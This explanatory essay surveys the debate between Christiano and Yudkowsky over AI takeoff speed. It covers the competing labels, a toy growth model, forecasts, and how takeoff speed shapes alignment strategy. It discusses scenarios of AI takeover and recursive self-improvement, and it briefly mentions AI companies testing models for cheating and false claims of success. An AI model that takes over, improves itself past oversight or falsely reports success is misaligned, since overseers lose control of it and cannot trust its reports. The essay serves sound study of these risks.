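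Some readers rejected the question itself. One thought world output would never double in four years or in one, and warned that a debate between an extreme position and a "hyper-extreme" one makes the extreme one look moderate. Another compared the debaters to a doctor who has to diagnose a lump from a blurry photograph and should order tests instead. Someone asked what the equivalent of a biopsy would be, but nobody had a good answer in 2022. The closest equivalent now is measuring how much AI speeds up AI research.

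### Gradualists and catastrophists, Prosers and Poets

A 2022 summary written for a competition at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the two sides "gradualists" and "catastrophists". The words recall an old argument among geologists about whether slow processes or sudden upheavals shaped the Earth. They work less well here, because "catastrophist" sounds like someone who expects a catastrophe, and Christiano fears one too. The summary also puts the two men at opposite ends of a spectrum, although Christiano gave a sudden takeoff a probability of about 30%.

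It does cover one argument that Alexander leaves out, about differences between people. Yudkowsky thinks remarkable people usually have no near-equals, even though human brains are very similar. He called this the "Sparse World Hypothesis" and counted it as another case in which gradualism sounds plausible but turns out wrong. He said Steve Jobs could offer a successor almost any amount of money and still couldn't find one with his taste. Yudkowsky had also written a long series of essays, largely to find people who would take alignment further than he had, and he thought this had mostly failed. Christiano replied that he wouldn't draw conclusions about AI from gaps between people. That seems right, since an AI company can improve a model by spending billions of dollars, but Jobs couldn't improve a candidate's taste that way.

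A review on LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate took place, calls the two camps "Prosers" and "Poets". Prosers are named after *prosaic alignment*, the attempt to align AI built with roughly today's methods. They tend to be optimistic, to expect a gradual takeoff and to trust experiments, whereas Poets tend to be pessimistic, to expect a sudden takeoff and to prefer theory.

These names combine three opinions that people can hold separately. The reviewer gave Yudkowsky as the typical Poet. Yudkowsky objected that he doesn't expect anyone to solve alignment on paper either, and the reviewer changed the description to "sort-of Poet". The reviewer also leans towards the Poets, but expects powerful AI later than either man does and is more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

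The review of Christiano's 2022 list of disagreements traces at least five of them to takeoff, but it connects about eleven with his complaint that Yudkowsky is overconfident. One of Christiano's examples was Yudkowsky's failed prediction that physicists would not find the Higgs boson. The reviewer largely accepts the complaint but doesn't find it reassuring, arguing by analogy that if engineers overlook something about a rocket, it is much more likely to explode than to use less fuel.

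The reviewer also proposes a kind of takeoff that fits neither side's view. In the passage that Alexander quotes from "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano denies that self-improvement causes a jump in AI's abilities, or even in their rate of growth. He has also modelled progress as a hyperbola, and a change of technology as one smooth curve overtaking another. The reviewer combines these ideas by supposing that two methods both follow the rule dA/dt = cA², but the newer one starts lower and has a larger c. The figures below are invented.

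| Month | Older method (c = 1/24) | Newer method (c = 1/6) | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 14 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The best available ability never jumps, but in month 12 it starts to grow four times as fast. The curve now becomes infinite in month 15, not in month 24 as everyone had expected. Anyone tracking only the leading systems would get no warning. But in month 6 the newer method, though still weaker, is already growing by 11% a month and the older one by less than 6%, so anyone who tracked both could see the change coming.

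An older forum thread describes a different dispute between Christiano and MIRI. The commenter who started it named two points of disagreement and was more pessimistic than either side on both. One was how much outside help people need to work out what they really value. Another participant imagined an AI that keeps a group of people safe in a sealed place for a century while they decide what to do with the future. The commenter thought 10,000 of the wisest people alive might succeed. Someone else replied that one person thinking for a day would be enough.

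The other axis is whether aligned AI can compete with unaligned AI. According to the commenter, Christiano only wanted aligned systems to keep up, while MIRI wanted them to get ahead and stop the others from setting off an intelligence explosion. Expectations about takeoff do matter here, because keeping up is enough only if no rival can suddenly pull far ahead.

### Why "slow" misled people

In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raymond Arnold, writing as Raemon (2024), complained about the usual terms. He had long thought a slow takeoff meant a "takeoff that takes longer calendar time than fast takeoff". He thinks Christiano popularised the term when Christiano happened to expect both smoother progress and later dates. But Raemon would weakly expect a smooth takeoff to finish sooner, because AI would be helping to build better AI throughout.

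The mistake could affect policy. A minister who heard in November 2026 that Christiano was known for predicting a slow takeoff might conclude that safety laws could wait, even though Christiano was warning about the next six to twelve months. Raemon expected this kind of confusion to have real consequences and offered to bet on it. He would rather people said "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard".

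Christiano's readers didn't all understand "fast" and "slow" takeoff the same way. One had always taken "fast" to describe the slope of the curve. Another distinguished the time until takeoff ends from the time between its beginning and its end, and someone suggested saying "months-long" or "years-long takeoff" instead. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it, so people should be willing to have the takeoff start earlier if it then lasts longer. This would seem contradictory to anyone who takes "slow" to mean "late". The paper also assumes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, means "slow, continuous takeoff" when he says "slow takeoff", since he usually leaves out "continuous".

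One AI forecaster would drop the idea of takeoff speed. He thinks Christiano's test is arbitrary, and that people use "slow takeoff" to assume other claims without arguing for them, such as that the public will have realized what is happening or that alignment will be easier. He would rather ask how many years will separate particular milestones, such as automating all AI research and automating nearly the whole economy. Someone replied that "fast" and "slow" are bad names for a sensible distinction, and that asking for dates replaces an argument about how AI works with shallow forecasting. Predictions about dates are easier to score, though, as the trouble over the bets showed.

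Alexander's later post *My AI Opinions* takes the milestone approach. He gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He also gives a 50% chance that the *diffusion gap*, the time from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs, is under ten years. During a gap of several years, the world could look the way Yudkowsky describes, with very capable AI and an ordinary-looking economy. Alexander doesn't think anyone knows how fast recursive self-improvement will go. He says it could fizzle out for lack of computing power, or it "could go vertical".

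### Why the answer matters

After the 2021 conversations appeared, a commenter wondered why the dispute mattered, since Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought alignment was very hard and seemed to disagree only about what the world would look like shortly before the end. The commenter doubted that Christiano would do anything differently if Yudkowsky was right.

A long reply listed what other people might do differently. On Yudkowsky's view, researchers have to foresee more of the problems, because they won't have years of weak general AI to learn from. A small group may be the first to build powerful AI, so governments matter less, and one excellent organisation matters more than good relations between many. Secrecy also matters more, because rivals are less likely to make the same discovery at about the same time. According to the reply, these differences are relative, and the two men might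 be close on some of them.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2022) argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* that the speed of takeoff affects what people worried about AI should work on now. If takeoff is sudden, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, and people who already worry about it will do most of the alignment research. If takeoff is gradual, companies will run into alignment problems in ordinary products and put many people to work on them. In that case, he argues, those who worry today should look for the problems that industry will neglect.

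This changed how Shlegeris saw Christiano's research. Christiano and Geoffrey Irving had proposed using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and having systems argue against each other. Shlegeris had thought that nobody else would have come up with these ideas. He came to think that companies would obviously try simple versions anyway, and that Christiano and Irving had worked out how far such methods could go. He also realised that he had kept misunderstanding colleagues even after they had mostly persuaded him that takeoff would be gradual, because he still pictured the work as if takeoff would be sudden.

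The tests that AI companies now run for cheating and false claims of success are the kind of industrial work Shlegeris expected. But a gradual takeoff may not help as much as his argument suggests. A critic of MIRI thinks Yudkowsky's view depends on the claim that humanity would fail even if it paused for ten years and could use human-level AI for alignment research. Someone else thought Yudkowsky would still bet on failure in that case but would give noticeably better odds of success. If the critic is right, Yudkowsky's pessimism depends much more on how hard alignment is than on how fast takeoff is.

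Alexander ends his post with Raemon's view that the gradual takeoff Christiano expects might be more frightening than a sudden one. Raemon argues that nobody can carefully plan a pivotal act in a world that keeps changing, and that "dumb, boring" systems could kill everyone before any AI starts improving itself. Even if people solve that problem, he says, they still have to deal with self-improving AI.

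### Optimists, pessimists and dates

Christiano is more hopeful than Yudkowsky but hardly optimistic, though people often describe him as the optimist. Christiano and Wiblin report that he thinks the world should probably slow down now. Large differences between people's estimates of the danger can rest on less evidence than they seem to. In odds, 30% and 90% differ by a factor of 21, so five independent observations that each doubled the odds would be more than enough to move someone from 30% to 90%.

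Christiano no longer has long timelines, but his view of how AI could take over has changed much less than his dates. Zvi says that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano described in November 2026 is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of how forecasters shortened their timelines that month, Zvi notes that people often mean different milestones by "timelines". He thinks there is a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027 but warns against treating it as the baseline.

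Alexander says that the "gradualist torch" passed from Hanson to Christiano, but he also describes how much they differ. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, and he expected the change to take decades. Christiano expects AI to come from machine learning and to transform the world within years, or possibly months, through the same feedback that Yudkowsky worries about.

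People at MIRI also differ among themselves. Soares and Yudkowsky have put different weight on self-improvement, and the commenter who described the two axes suspected that Soares wanted aligned AI to win outright only because he was pessimistic about what would happen if it merely kept up. Shlegeris's circle disagrees with MIRI's public strategy, and some MIRI staff reportedly share those concerns.

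### Reviews and newspapers

Reviewers said little about takeoff when they introduced MIRI's 2025 book. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* presents a single claim, that AI companies will end life on Earth if they succeed, and says the only thing that matters is whether this is correct. The news site Transformer opens its review by recounting how Yudkowsky set out to build superhuman AI, realised it might be deadly and turned to warning people. In Asterisk, Collier begins by asking whether readers should take the book seriously. She says its intended audience is the majority who haven't read "millions of words of internecine AI safety debates".

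That audience may be why the dispute with Christiano is so easy to leave out. Somebody who has never considered whether AI could kill everyone has little use for an argument about how quickly it would become able to. Collier and people who replied to her did discuss sudden takeoff, but they already knew the debate. Another reviewer divides those who worry about AI into MIRI and the "incrementalists". He thinks both camps sincerely hold their views, and that each also considers its own message better publicity. The incrementalists want to stay on good terms with universities, companies and governments, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messages. The camps do disagree about publicity, but either could hold its opinion on that whatever it believed about takeoff.

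These few publications can't show how the press as a whole covered the book. The headlines about Christiano in the autumn of 2026 are also a small sample, but they follow a similar pattern. Most introduce him as an OpenAI board member and lead with a danger or a probability. Mint called him OpenAI's new "safety hire", although he had joined the board of its foundation. Headlines like these make Christiano and Yudkowsky sound much alike, as two experts who say AI may kill most people. They leave out what Christiano expects to happen first and how much people could still learn from it.
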